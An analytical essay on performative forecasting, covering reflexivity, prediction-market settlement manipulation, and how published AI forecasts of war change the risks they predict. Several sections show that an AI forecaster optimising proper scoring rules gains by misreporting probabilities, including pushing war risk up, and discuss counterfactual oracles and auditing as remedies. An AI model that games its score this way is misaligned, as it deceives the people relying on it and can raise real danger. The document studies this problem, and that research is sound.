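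To isolate the effect of the grade, researchers need grades that change when the companies don't. This happened in 1982, when Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones. The economist Tony Tang found that companies given better grades in the split later borrowed more cheaply than those given worse ones. A grade can therefore change a company's costs, just as a military threat can raise a threatened state's. It is much less certain that this pushes many borrowers into default. The arithmetic above suggests that the effect matters mainly for borrowers already close to default, as with bank runs.

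### Soros's reflexivity

George Soros set out his theory of reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In his account, people in a market try to understand the situation and profit from it, but their trades change that situation. They are therefore always partly wrong, and their mistakes can drive prices for years. One of his examples is lending against property.

Suppose each buyer has $20,000 in savings and pays that plus whatever a bank will lend. If banks lend 75% of last year's price, prices settle at $80,000. Now the banks decide that houses are safer than they thought and lend 85%. Over the next three years, prices rise to $88,000, $94,800 and about $100,600. Few borrowers default, because anyone in trouble can sell at a profit, and the banks take this as proof that they were right. If they then become more cautious and lend 75% again, prices fall back towards $80,000, slightly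 less than the last buyers borrowed.

The standard objection to Soros's idea of "reflexivity" is that economists already had models in which expectations change outcomes, such as Grunberg and Modigliani's commodity market and Diamond and Dybvig's bank, so a new word adds little. Soros's version also gives no way to predict when a boom will end. Sympathisers reply that people in the usual models end up with correct expectations, as when depositors expect a bank run and get one. Soros's bankers are wrong throughout the boom, because they judge their loans by prices that their own lending has raised.

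The reply has some merit, although economists can also model mistaken lenders, as in the simple housing formula. Soros's emphasis suits conflict forecasting because it draws attention to people who mistake their own influence for evidence, as the KGB did when it counted alarming reports that its own orders had produced.

### Moving the price to win the bet

A trader who has bet on an asset's price can try to make the bet come true by trading the asset. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it began. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 of these contracts, and Bitcoin is just below its starting price with ten seconds left. Buying a large amount of Bitcoin may push it above its starting price, and selling afterwards may lose $2,000. The contracts pay $20,000 if the push works, so the attempt is profitable on average if it has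 more than a one-in-ten chance of changing the result.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs that traders were doing this. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was nearly four times as large in windows when the contract was close to even as in other windows. In those close windows, the price typically reversed about a quarter of its last-minute move within ten seconds, which doesn't usually happen after real news.

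Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. In ordinary windows, a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a late burst of trading ran against it, it lost 34% of the time. Any sharp late move would make some favourites lose, whatever the trader's motive, so the reversal and the absence of a similar effect in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts are better evidence of manipulation.

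The researchers identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. They picked the accounts by their profits, so some were probably just lucky. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. It soon took that average over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts chosen the same way made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Lucky accounts would have stopped winning too, but luck can't explain why late bursts of trading stopped deciding the results.

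Some war contracts could use a similar safeguard. One officer has less power over the total number of drone strikes in a quarter than over whether a strike happens before midnight, so a contract on the total is harder for that officer to influence. Averaging isn't possible for a contract on a single raid.

### The advantage of striking first

An undefended border is an opportunity for an attacker, much as an underpriced share is for an investor, and a published forecast can help remove that opportunity. Investors remove it themselves by competing for it, but in war the target has to strengthen its defences, and mobilisation takes time. Investors who expect a pattern to fade may rush to trade on it, which makes it fade sooner, whereas an attacker who rushes to act before the border is defended starts the war. A warning is therefore most likely to prevent the attack it predicts when the target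 can strengthen its defences before the attacker can move.

A run becomes a danger when waiting could leave a side worse off than attacking first. Suppose a general scores peace as 0, a war that his own side starts as −40, and a war that the enemy starts as −100, because the enemy would destroy his aircraft on the ground. Attacking gives him the better expected score if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. If he can scatter his aircraft so that a war the enemy starts scores −50, the threshold rises to 80%. If he believed a forecast of a 60% chance of enemy attack, he would strike in the first case and wait in the second. If the generals on both sides have the first set of scores and read the same forecast, each also has to fear that the other has made the same calculation.

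Scattering aircraft reduces generals' incentive to strike first, somewhat as deposit insurance reduces savers' incentive to withdraw their money first. The comparison shouldn't be too reassuring, though, because a sound bank could close for a week and reopen, or borrow from other banks, while an army that has lost its aircraft can't recover them by showing that the rumour was false.

By this test, the American warnings about Ukraine were unlikely to cause a panicked first strike. Ukraine had little to gain from attacking the Russian army first, and Russia had little reason to fear that it would. The logic of a run applied to Ukraine's civilians and their savings, which is what Zelensky said he was worried about. The military danger was greater in November 1983, because Soviet planners expected that American missiles could reach Moscow in eight minutes. A public forecast of nuclear war that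 week, if believed, could have pushed both sides towards firing first, although each had some reason to wait because its submarine missiles were hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

The institute watching the border may therefore learn most from how the two countries keep their aircraft. If both park them in the open at a few bases, a high published figure is more likely to have the effect it has in the mobilisation example. If the aircraft are in shelters and the neighbour would respond mainly by mining its own roads, the defence example is the better guide.

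## What an AI forecaster should report when its forecast will be read

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones. An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines several estimates. An institute watching a tense border and the generals on both sides can all ask one for the probability of invasion every few minutes, and whoever runs the system has to decide which probability to give them.

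### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100 on its index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports this autumn's scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

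The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical estimate of how they would have done on today's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result.

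Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by setting people and bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. But de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August, including first.

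There is less evidence about war. ForecastBench generates some of its questions from databases, including one of armed violence, and in July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the database questions as a whole. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses a test devoted to conflict, in which a model receives 60 days of data and judges whether deaths in the next two weeks will exceed 130% of their recent level. The main set has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and deaths rose that much in 21% of them. Always answering 21% would give a Brier score of 0.17, so a model must score below that to show any skill. All five countries already had fighting, and an invasion across a quiet border is rarer and probably harder to foresee.

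Models may also have much less information about some wars than others, a problem that *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines. Testing them on old crises can be misleading because their training data may include how those crises ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to act as if it hasn't seen the outcome doesn't make it forecast the way it would if it really hadn't.

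### One model and many readers

Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts, which appeal to large organisations because they are fast. Anthony Vassalo of RAND said that human forecasters would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND follows (press article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so most people will soon have a comparable forecaster on their phones.

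Some users trade on an AI's forecasts instead of publishing them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, according to one founder, an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A newspaper that quotes the market price may then be repeating the AI's forecast without knowing it.

When many people rely on one model, they share its mistakes. Suppose five allied governments each have a 20% chance of missing a threat. All five will miss it about one time in 3,000 if their analysts work independently, but one time in five if they all rely on the same model. The attacker can also ask that model and learn roughly what the defenders have been told, which it couldn't do if their estimates were secret.

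An AI forecaster may also mistake the effects of its own forecast for new evidence. Suppose new satellite images lead the institute's AI to raise its forecast from 20% to 40%. Traders copy the forecast, which raises the market price. If the AI treats the higher price as further evidence, as strong as the images, it raises its forecast to 64%. Another round takes it to 83%, although nothing has happened at the border. The KGB's reporting cycle worked much like this, but its stations reported every fortnight, whereas an AI could go through several rounds in an afternoon.

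Reading prices is already normal practice. ForecastBench gives each system the current market price on prediction-market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than the price they received, and that none reliably beat it. Copying the price is therefore a good strategy for accuracy, so developers may be tempted to build systems that rely on it. A company can filter out articles that quote its own forecast by name, but it can't easily filter out trades by anonymous people who read that forecast. For now, models also tend to err in the opposite direction. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a study in which they revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived.

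### How far people move towards an AI's number

Logg et al. (2019) asked 301 online workers and 70 American national security professionals for probabilities of events such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by mid-2017. Everyone then saw the same advice, but some read that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. The online workers changed their forecasts more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. The professionals largely ignored the advice whatever its source, and were less accurate than the online workers who thought it came from an algorithm.

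That was years before chatbots, and attitudes may have changed. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw a recommendation and forecast again. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to 0.65 to recommendations labelled as AI advice, and 0.55 to those labelled as a human expert's. Calculating the weights separately for each participant and then averaging them gave about 0.4 for every label. If people treated the risk of invasion the same way, someone who thought it was 20% and then read a forecast of 60% would move to between 36% and 46%. But the researchers had written the "AI" numbers in advance, and the participants were forecasting quantities, not probabilities.

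People differ widely in how they use AI forecasts, and averages hide this. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a study of forecasting teams, found that some members adopted the model's answer with little thought, while others used it to check a guess they had already made. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people are slow to change their minds in response to AI advice and treat it differently depending on whether it agrees with them. A general who expects war may therefore be moved by a 70% forecast of war and dismiss a 20% one. Asking the general beforehand whether they prefer human or algorithmic advice may not help predict their response. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people's stated preferences between the two did not predict how they used advice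 on geopolitics.

People can also change a decision because they think an AI has predicted it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take a closed box alone or the box plus a guaranteed dollar. Of those who believed that an AI would fill the box according to its prediction of their choice, 41% gave up the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled it. Giving up the dollar may have been sensible, because a good predictor would reward people who took only the box. It would be much more worrying if a president read that war was 90% likely and stopped looking for alternatives. The effect isn't limited to AI. In other scenarios, more people gave up the reward when the predictor was a human expert than when it was an AI.

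These experiments measure opinions and small bets, and nobody has measured what ministers do after reading an AI's forecast of war. If the professionals in 2016 were typical, a published number would influence depositors and people thinking of fleeing sooner than military planners.

### Five answers to the same question

The two border examples can show the effect of an AI's choice of answer. In the defence example, suppose the chance that the neighbour calls up its reserves equals the published forecast, and that a call-up cuts the risk of invasion from 60% to 10%. In the mobilisation example, suppose the chance that both armies mobilise equals the forecast, and that mobilising raises the risk from 20% to 70%. These assumptions give the response functions used so far.

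| What the AI reports | Defence example | Risk that follows | Mobilisation example | Risk that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-publication probability | 60% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Correct public forecast | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Conditional forecast | 60% without a call-up, 10% with one | 10%, if the neighbour calls up its reserves | 20% without mobilisation, 70% with it | 20%, if neither army mobilises |
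| Number with the best consequences | 100% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Nothing | – | 60% | – | 20% |

The no-publication probability shows readers how dangerous the situation was before anyone reacted to the forecast. The AI can estimate it without a theory of its own influence, which is a great advantage, and Grunberg and Modigliani thought this private prediction was the hard part anyway. But in the defence example, most readers will take 60% as the risk they face now, although publication has halved it. The label "if nobody had been warned" would make the number accurate, but readers often overlook labels. In the Senate experiment, one in ten people read a chance of winning as a share of the vote. The AI would also seem alarmist in the defence example, because war would follow only 30% of its 60% forecasts, and complacent in the mobilisation example.

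The correct public forecast gives the current risk with everyone's reactions included, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues use it as their standard of honesty. It suits a family deciding whether to leave the border region. It can badly mislead the neighbour's defence minister, because the 40% forecast assumes a 40% chance that the minister will call up the reserves. Without a call-up the risk is 60%, so a minister who decides that 40% is tolerable and does nothing is accepting a 60% risk.

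### When several forecasts are correct

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after a published forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so f(p) = p at those values. Suppose the border crisis has the same response function, with armies instead of depositors reacting to the forecast. The 60% forecast is correct only if readers believe exactly that number, so in practice the forecaster is choosing between 10% and 90%.

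An AI can't use accuracy to choose between the two correct forecasts, because both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. If it chose only by score, it would have no reason to prefer peace. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an AI should ideally choose good correct forecasts over bad ones, or that people should use it only where there is a single correct forecast and that forecast is desirable. Somebody still has to judge which forecasts are good and find out how many correct ones there are.

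Publishing the lowest correct risk works for the bank, where the chance of a run would be about 8% if nobody published anything, so publishing 10% changes little. The rule is less convincing for war if rumours have already persuaded most people that war is 70% likely. Publishing 10% would then be an attempt to persuade two armies to stand down, and it would be accurate only if they believed it. If they ignored it, the institute would have published a false reassurance during the most dangerous week of the crisis. The rule would also miss cases where the risk of war is low for a bad reason, such as the smaller country giving up a province.

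When a bank is at risk of a run, a central bank could reasonably choose which forecast to publish, since it has a public duty to prevent runs and can lend money to make the calm forecast come true. No institution has a comparable role between two hostile countries, and a company based in one of them is a poor substitute. The company could at least set its rule for choosing a forecast before any crisis and publish it, so that nobody could accuse it of picking a number to suit a government. Competing companies would also need to use the same rule. If one published 10% and another 90%, and readers averaged the two, the risk would be about 48% and both forecasts would be wrong.

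### Conditional forecasts

The table makes conditional forecasts look best. In both examples, a government that wants peace can see what to do, and no number is false. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scenarios likewise give future temperatures for different levels of pollution. Boeken and colleagues defend conditional forecasts because, under the right conditions, publishing them doesn't change whether they are correct.

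A forecast influences actions, such as calling up reserves, and the actions influence whether war comes. Suppose that, in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, every route from the forecast to the war passes through the listed actions, and no hidden factor affects both the actions and the war. Then the risk given each action is provably the same whatever the AI publishes, so a correct conditional forecast exists. If the diagram leaves any other route open, then provably some set of probabilities consistent with it has no correct conditional forecast.

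The condition about hidden factors is easy to overlook. Suppose the United Nations sends peacekeepers if the forecast is high or if its secret intelligence is alarming, and the intelligence is alarming in half of all crises. With peacekeepers in place, the risk of war is 60% when the intelligence is alarming and 20% when it isn't. After a low forecast, peacekeepers go only to crises with alarming intelligence, so the risk with peacekeepers is 60%. After a high forecast, they go to every crisis, so the risk is 40%. The forecast affects only the decision to send peacekeepers, but the right answer to "how likely is war if peacekeepers go?" still depends on what the AI published.

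The other condition fails when the enemy reads the forecast. In the defence example, the AI publishes a risk of war of 60% without a call-up and 10% with one. The attacker's generals learn from this that they should strike before the reserves are in place. Suppose they attack during the call-up in four crises out of ten, and the risk is 10% in the other six. The risk with a call-up is then 46% instead of the published 10%. If they attack during the call-up more than about 56% of the time, calling up the reserves makes war more likely than doing nothing.

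Adding the attacker's responses to the list helps only a little. The AI could give the risk if the neighbour calls up its reserves and the attacker brings the invasion forward, but a forecast of war that assumes an early invasion is useless. It could also publish the 46%, but the attacker may respond to that number too, so the AI must again look for a correct public forecast, now for each action. If only the neighbour's government sees the numbers, the problem mostly disappears, which is a reason to give conditional forecasts in private.

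A conditional forecast can also contain a number that nobody can check. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of conflict without a call-up of the neighbour's reserves and 10% with one, and the neighbour always calls them up after reading it, the 60% can never be tested. Boeken and colleagues distinguish accuracy about actions that can follow the forecast from accuracy about actions that can't. An AI could be perfectly accurate about the first kind and make up its numbers for the second.

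Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. A minister wants to know whether a call-up would cause peace, but conditional probabilities can mislead about causes, as market prices for sending a second carrier could have done. One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of other circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. The forecasts would still leave out secret intelligence, which the AI doesn't have.

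Nobody can rerun a real crisis to see whether a forecaster's advice was right, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens. These experiments could show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences, though players in a game may be easier to predict than a real cabinet.

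### The most useful number, and no number

The correct public forecast is 40% in both examples, so the AI can publish it without knowing which example it is in. Publishing the number with the best consequences is easy to defend if the AI does know. But if it thought the two examples equally likely, it would expect a risk of 40% whatever number it published, because any change in the forecast that lowered the risk in one example would raise it equally in the other. The AI would then be giving up its honesty without reducing the expected risk.

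It is also harder for an AI than for a human expert to keep up a false number, because anyone can ask the same system whether peace will last until June, or what they should pay for a contract on the war, and notice that the answers don't match. If people came to believe the system's forecasts only half as much, publishing 100% in the defence example would leave the risk at 35%, not 10%.

Liu and Sinchaisri work out what an adviser should say when some listeners will also ask an AI. The adviser has to exaggerate in the direction opposite to the AI's error, but one number can't suit both the people who ask and those who don't. Suppose an institute wants readers to believe the chance of conflict is 50%, but their first guess is 20% and a rival chatbot also gives 20%. Half the readers ask the chatbot, and all of them weigh everything they have seen equally, including their own first guess. The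 institute's best number is then 89%, which leaves those who didn't ask at 55% and those who did at 43%. Such an institute is managing opinion, and there is no definite point at which its number stops being advice and becomes pressure. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point, that the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there.

An AI's refusal to forecast gives readers information unless they know it would have refused however dangerous the crisis was. Suppose 10 of every 100 crises are dangerous, and the AI refuses to forecast half of those and about 5% of the rest. A reader who sees a refusal can then raise their estimate of the chance that the crisis is dangerous from 10% to 53%, so the refusal works as a warning that nobody can check. To prevent this, a company has to make its AI refuse every question of a certain type, such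 as all questions about invasions, even where the border is safe. People could then turn to another company's model, so the refusals may only change whose forecast they read.

The case for silence is strongest in the mobilisation example, where it leaves the risk at 20%. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, suggest that forecasters compare the likely harm of publishing with the likely harm of not publishing. By that test silence isn't a safe default, because it leaves the risk at 60% in the defence example and gives families near the border no warning in either example. Harford also points out that people learn from making forecasts, and that they miss this if a machine gives them a number. That is a reason for ministries to run their own forecasting exercises, which they can do even if the AI reports its forecast.

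For a system open to everyone, the correct public forecast seems best, with a note that it already accounts for likely reactions. The threatened government also needs the conditional numbers and should get them privately. The company can do this only if it knows who is asking, because an attacker with an ordinary account can also ask about reserves and call-up times.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

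Some AI safety researchers would rather build systems that have no reason to influence anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke with the view that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, should ideally not think about influencing the world at all. In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle as a way to achieve this.

After the AI writes its forecast, a random device decides whether anyone may read it. Suppose the device erases the forecast in one crisis out of fifty, and the AI is then scored on what happened. In the other forty-nine, people read the forecast and the AI gets a fixed score whatever happens. The AI can't raise its score by changing readers' behaviour, so it does best by reporting the probability of conflict if the forecast is not published.

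The method removes a motive, but the forecasts still affect the people who read them. The no-publication probability is as misleading as before unless the institute knows the response function and uses it to convert the probability. Erasing warnings can also do harm. In the defence example, each erased warning leaves the risk of war at 60% instead of 30%, so erasing ten would mean about three extra wars. With a hundred crises a year and an erasure rate of one in fifty, the AI would get only two scores a year, far too few to learn from. The institute could erase forecasts more often on unimportant questions, but the AI might then learn habits that don't carry over to wars.

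Making sure that nobody reads the forecast is also hard when millions of people use the same model. If the institute erases its copy's answer and a newspaper publishes another copy's, the outcome still reflects the model's forecast. The scored copy could then do better if the other copies' forecasts pushed events towards a predictable result. The institute would have to erase the answers of every copy, and perhaps those of competitors' models trained on similar data. Scoring the AI on past events would make erasure unnecessary, since nobody could have read its forecasts at the time, but a model may already know how those events ended.

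In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike an agent, the system would have no goals and take no actions in the world. It would not forecast 90% rather than 10% in order to be proved right, or sound confident to please its user.

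But a forecaster without motives can still do harm. A rule tying a pre-emptive attack to the score from the KGB's computer model could have started a war. Where several forecasts are correct, the system's training or the wording of the question would still determine which one it gave, and that influence could be harder to notice than a deliberate choice. A company that stopped its forecaster from acting as an agent might also fall behind, because the most accurate forecasters of 2026 already act as agents when they do research, planning searches and starting helper programs.

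The most serious objection is that a person can supply the goal that Scientist AI lacks. A government could ask it how likely war would be if newspapers published a forecast of 0%, then 1%, and so on up to 100%. The 101 honest answers would show how the published forecast affects the chance of war, and a government that wanted war could publish the number that made it most likely.

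## Scoring a forecaster who can influence the outcome

An AI company can decide that its system should publish the correct forecast, but the system will learn to do so only if correct forecasts earn the best scores. Proper scoring rules normally ensure this. They rely on an assumption, which John McCarthy stated in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the person buying the forecast can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues point out that most later work on scoring makes the same assumption. But when a forecast of war changes the odds of war, a forecaster can often earn a better score by publishing a wrong number.

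### A forecaster nobody listens to

Suppose an analyst on another continent thinks the risk of an invasion is 30%, and nobody near the border will ever read the forecast. If the analyst reports p, the Brier score will be (1 − p)² if war comes and p² if it doesn't. The expected score is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7.

The first term on the right is the analyst's error, which is zero for a report of 30%. The second term, 0.21, measures how unpredictable the event is. It would be 0.25 for a risk of 50% and zero if the outcome were certain. The analyst can't change it, so an honest report gets the lowest expected score, which is the best. The expected score is 0.21 for a report of 30%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 0%.

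For a forecaster with influence, the risk is f(p) instead of a fixed 30%, and the expected score becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p)).

The forecaster now controls both terms, and may gain by accepting some error in return for a more predictable event.

### Three border crises

In the defence example, f(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p. Multiplying out the formula above gives p² − 2p × f(p) + f(p), and putting in this response function gives

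p² − 2p × (0.60 − 0.5p) + 0.60 − 0.5p = 2p² − 1.7p + 0.60.

This curve is lowest where its slope, 4p − 1.7, is zero, so the best-scoring forecast is 42.5%. Publishing it lowers the risk to 38.75%, so the forecast is wrong by 3.75 points, which adds 0.0014 to the score. The correct forecast of 40% would have left the risk at 40%. Because 38.75% is further from 50%, the outcome is slightly easier to predict, which takes 0.0027 off the score.

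In the mobilisation example, f(p) = 0.20 + 0.5p, so the p² terms in the expected score cancel, leaving 0.20 + 0.1p. Raising the forecast always makes this score worse, so the best-scoring forecast is 0%, even though the risk is then 20%.

A third crisis involves the same kind of armies on a tenser border, where the risk would be 35% if the institute published nothing. Here f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p and the expected score is 0.35 − 0.2p, so the best-scoring forecast is 100%.

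| Example | Correct forecast | Its expected score | Best-scoring forecast | Its expected score | Risk that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 40% | 0.240 | 42.5% | 0.239 | 38.75% |
| Mobilisation | 40% | 0.240 | 0% | 0.200 | 20% |
| High-tension | 70% | 0.210 | 100% | 0.150 | 85% |

In the high-tension example, a forecaster who cares only about the score raises the risk of war from 70% to 85%, which improves the score from 0.21 to 0.15. In the mobilisation example, a forecaster with the same motive halves the risk. The Brier score rewards pushing the risk away from 50%, toward either war or peace. If the no-publication risk on the high-tension border were 24%, the best-scoring forecast would be 0% and the risk would stay at 24%. If it were 26%, the best-scoring forecast would be 100% and the risk would rise to 76%.

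A human forecaster probably wouldn't discover this by trial and error. In the defence example, an institute comparing the average scores of 40% and 42.5% forecasts would need tens of thousands of crises to detect the difference. But anyone who knows the response function can work out the best-scoring forecast in a few lines of algebra.

### How large the errors are

For any smooth response function, if the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100%, it satisfies

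p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − 0.5).

A correct forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best-scoring forecast only if it is exactly 50% or the response function is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the response function is drawn at random from a reasonably varied family of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 100% is also correct is zero.

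They also show that damped reactions, which guarantee a single correct forecast, don't solve the problem. Suppose readers are so suggestible that the risk always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then correct, and 0% and 100% have the best expected Brier scores because they make the outcome certain. If readers are slightly less suggestible, so that a forecast of p leads to a risk of f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p, only 40% is correct. A forecast of 0% is now wrong, since the risk is 4%, but its expected score is 0.04, which is better than the correct forecast's 0.24.

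The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true risk is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. If each point on the forecast moves the risk by at most a tenth of a point, the gap is at most 5 points, because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%.

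Five points can matter a lot when the risk is low, as it usually is for a country at peace. Suppose the correct forecast is 10% and each point on the forecast raises the risk by a tenth of a point. The best-scoring forecast is then 5%, although the risk is 9.5%. If each point raises the risk by a fifth of a point, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, although the risk is 8%. An early-warning system that learned to maximise its score would stop warning about the countries where a warning would be most useful.

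Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 response functions at random and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average gap between forecast and truth was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. The gap depended more on how far the correct forecast was from equal chances for all five outcomes than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome. Nobody knows whether real response functions resemble these random ones.

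The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, does somewhat better than the Brier score. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, its largest possible error is less than half as large. It also matters in practice because developers use it to train language models to predict text. In the mobilisation example, the best-scoring forecast under this rule is about 18%, and the risk is then 29%. This is better than forecasting 0% when the risk is 20%, at least for a reader who might take 0% literally, but it is still wrong by 11 points.

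### Changing the rule

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some proper scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, if the slope of f has a known limit. Their rule makes the penalty for a given mistake grow exponentially with the probability of the event. The error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by the growth rate, K. With a slope of one half, as in the three crises, K = 50 keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

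The drawback is that some mistakes then matter far more than others. With K = 50, the rule penalizes a small mistake at 75% risk about 70 billion times as heavily as the same mistake at 25%. An AI trained this way would learn almost nothing about the quieter crises, and no institute could pay a human forecaster on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with equally small errors has this drawback. A looser standard is more practical. K = 10 limits the error to 5 points, compared with up to 25 under the Brier score, and penalizes a mistake at 75% only about 150 times as heavily as one at 25%.

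When several forecasts would be correct, these rules also favour one over the others. The highest correct forecast scores best if penalties grow with the probability of war, and the lowest scores best if they grow with the probability of peace. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, an institute could use the second kind of rule to steer its forecaster towards 10%. But the forecaster would then have very little reason to be accurate in the most dangerous crises, because a mistake there would hardly affect the score.

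No such repair exists for three or more outcomes, such as peace, a limited border war and a full invasion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some error remains under any rule, and that it grows in proportion to the forecaster's influence. The proven minimum error is small, roughly a tenth of a percentage point when each one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by a tenth of a point. The theorem rules out a perfect rule but leaves open whether one with tolerable errors exists.

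*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to check the forecaster's honesty directly, such as an investigation that demands a financial institution's internal documents. The expected penalty grows with the gap between the forecast and the truth. If it equals the square of that gap, the best report in the mobilisation example rises from 0% to 35%, and a penalty ten times as large raises it to 39.5%. It never quite reaches 40%, because the scoring rule still rewards a lower forecast. Chan proposes dropping the score, paying the forecaster a flat fee, and relying on the audit alone.

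An auditor would have to know the truth, or at least what the forecaster believed. For example, an institute's private emails might show that its analysts estimated 40% but published 0%. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast can look as plausible as a right one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an AI system.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the unpredictability term from the score, so that only the error counts. This requires more than one outcome for each forecast. Suppose the institute publishes the same forecast in two similar crises. The scorer squares the gap between the forecast and the share of the crises that ended in war, then subtracts 0.25 if exactly one did. For a correct forecast of 40%, the score is 0.16 if both crises end peacefully, −0.24 if one ends in war and 0.36 if both do, which averages to zero. A forecast of 0% in the mobilisation example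 averages 0.04. With this correction, the correct forecast has the best expected score in all three crises.

The two crises must have the same response function, and the outcome of one must not affect the other. If they always ended the same way, the correction would never apply and the score would be the ordinary Brier score. The method therefore suits forecasts for hundreds of small districts better than forecasts of one large invasion, though fighting often spreads between neighbouring districts.

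### Scoring advice about a decision

Ordinary scoring can also reward dishonesty in conditional forecasts, the remedy that looked best for a government choosing what to do. Suppose a minister will either open talks, which would lead to war 50% of the time, or call up the reserves, which would lead to war 75% of the time. The minister will choose whichever option the forecaster rates as safer. An honest forecaster sends the minister into talks and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely claims that talks carry an 80% risk, and truthfully reports 75% for the reserves, sends the minister to the reserves and expects a better score of 0.19. The false forecast makes war more likely, and nobody can show that the 80% was wrong, because the talks never took place.

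Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues adapt their example and prove a wider impossibility theorem. Suppose the risk after each action doesn't depend on the forecast, so a correct conditional forecast certainly exists. Any ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment, will still sometimes favour a false forecast, and even the forecast's number for the action the minister takes can be false. The proof uses the case of a minister who chooses the harder-to-predict option whenever the forecast is nearly correct, so the forecaster does better by misreporting.

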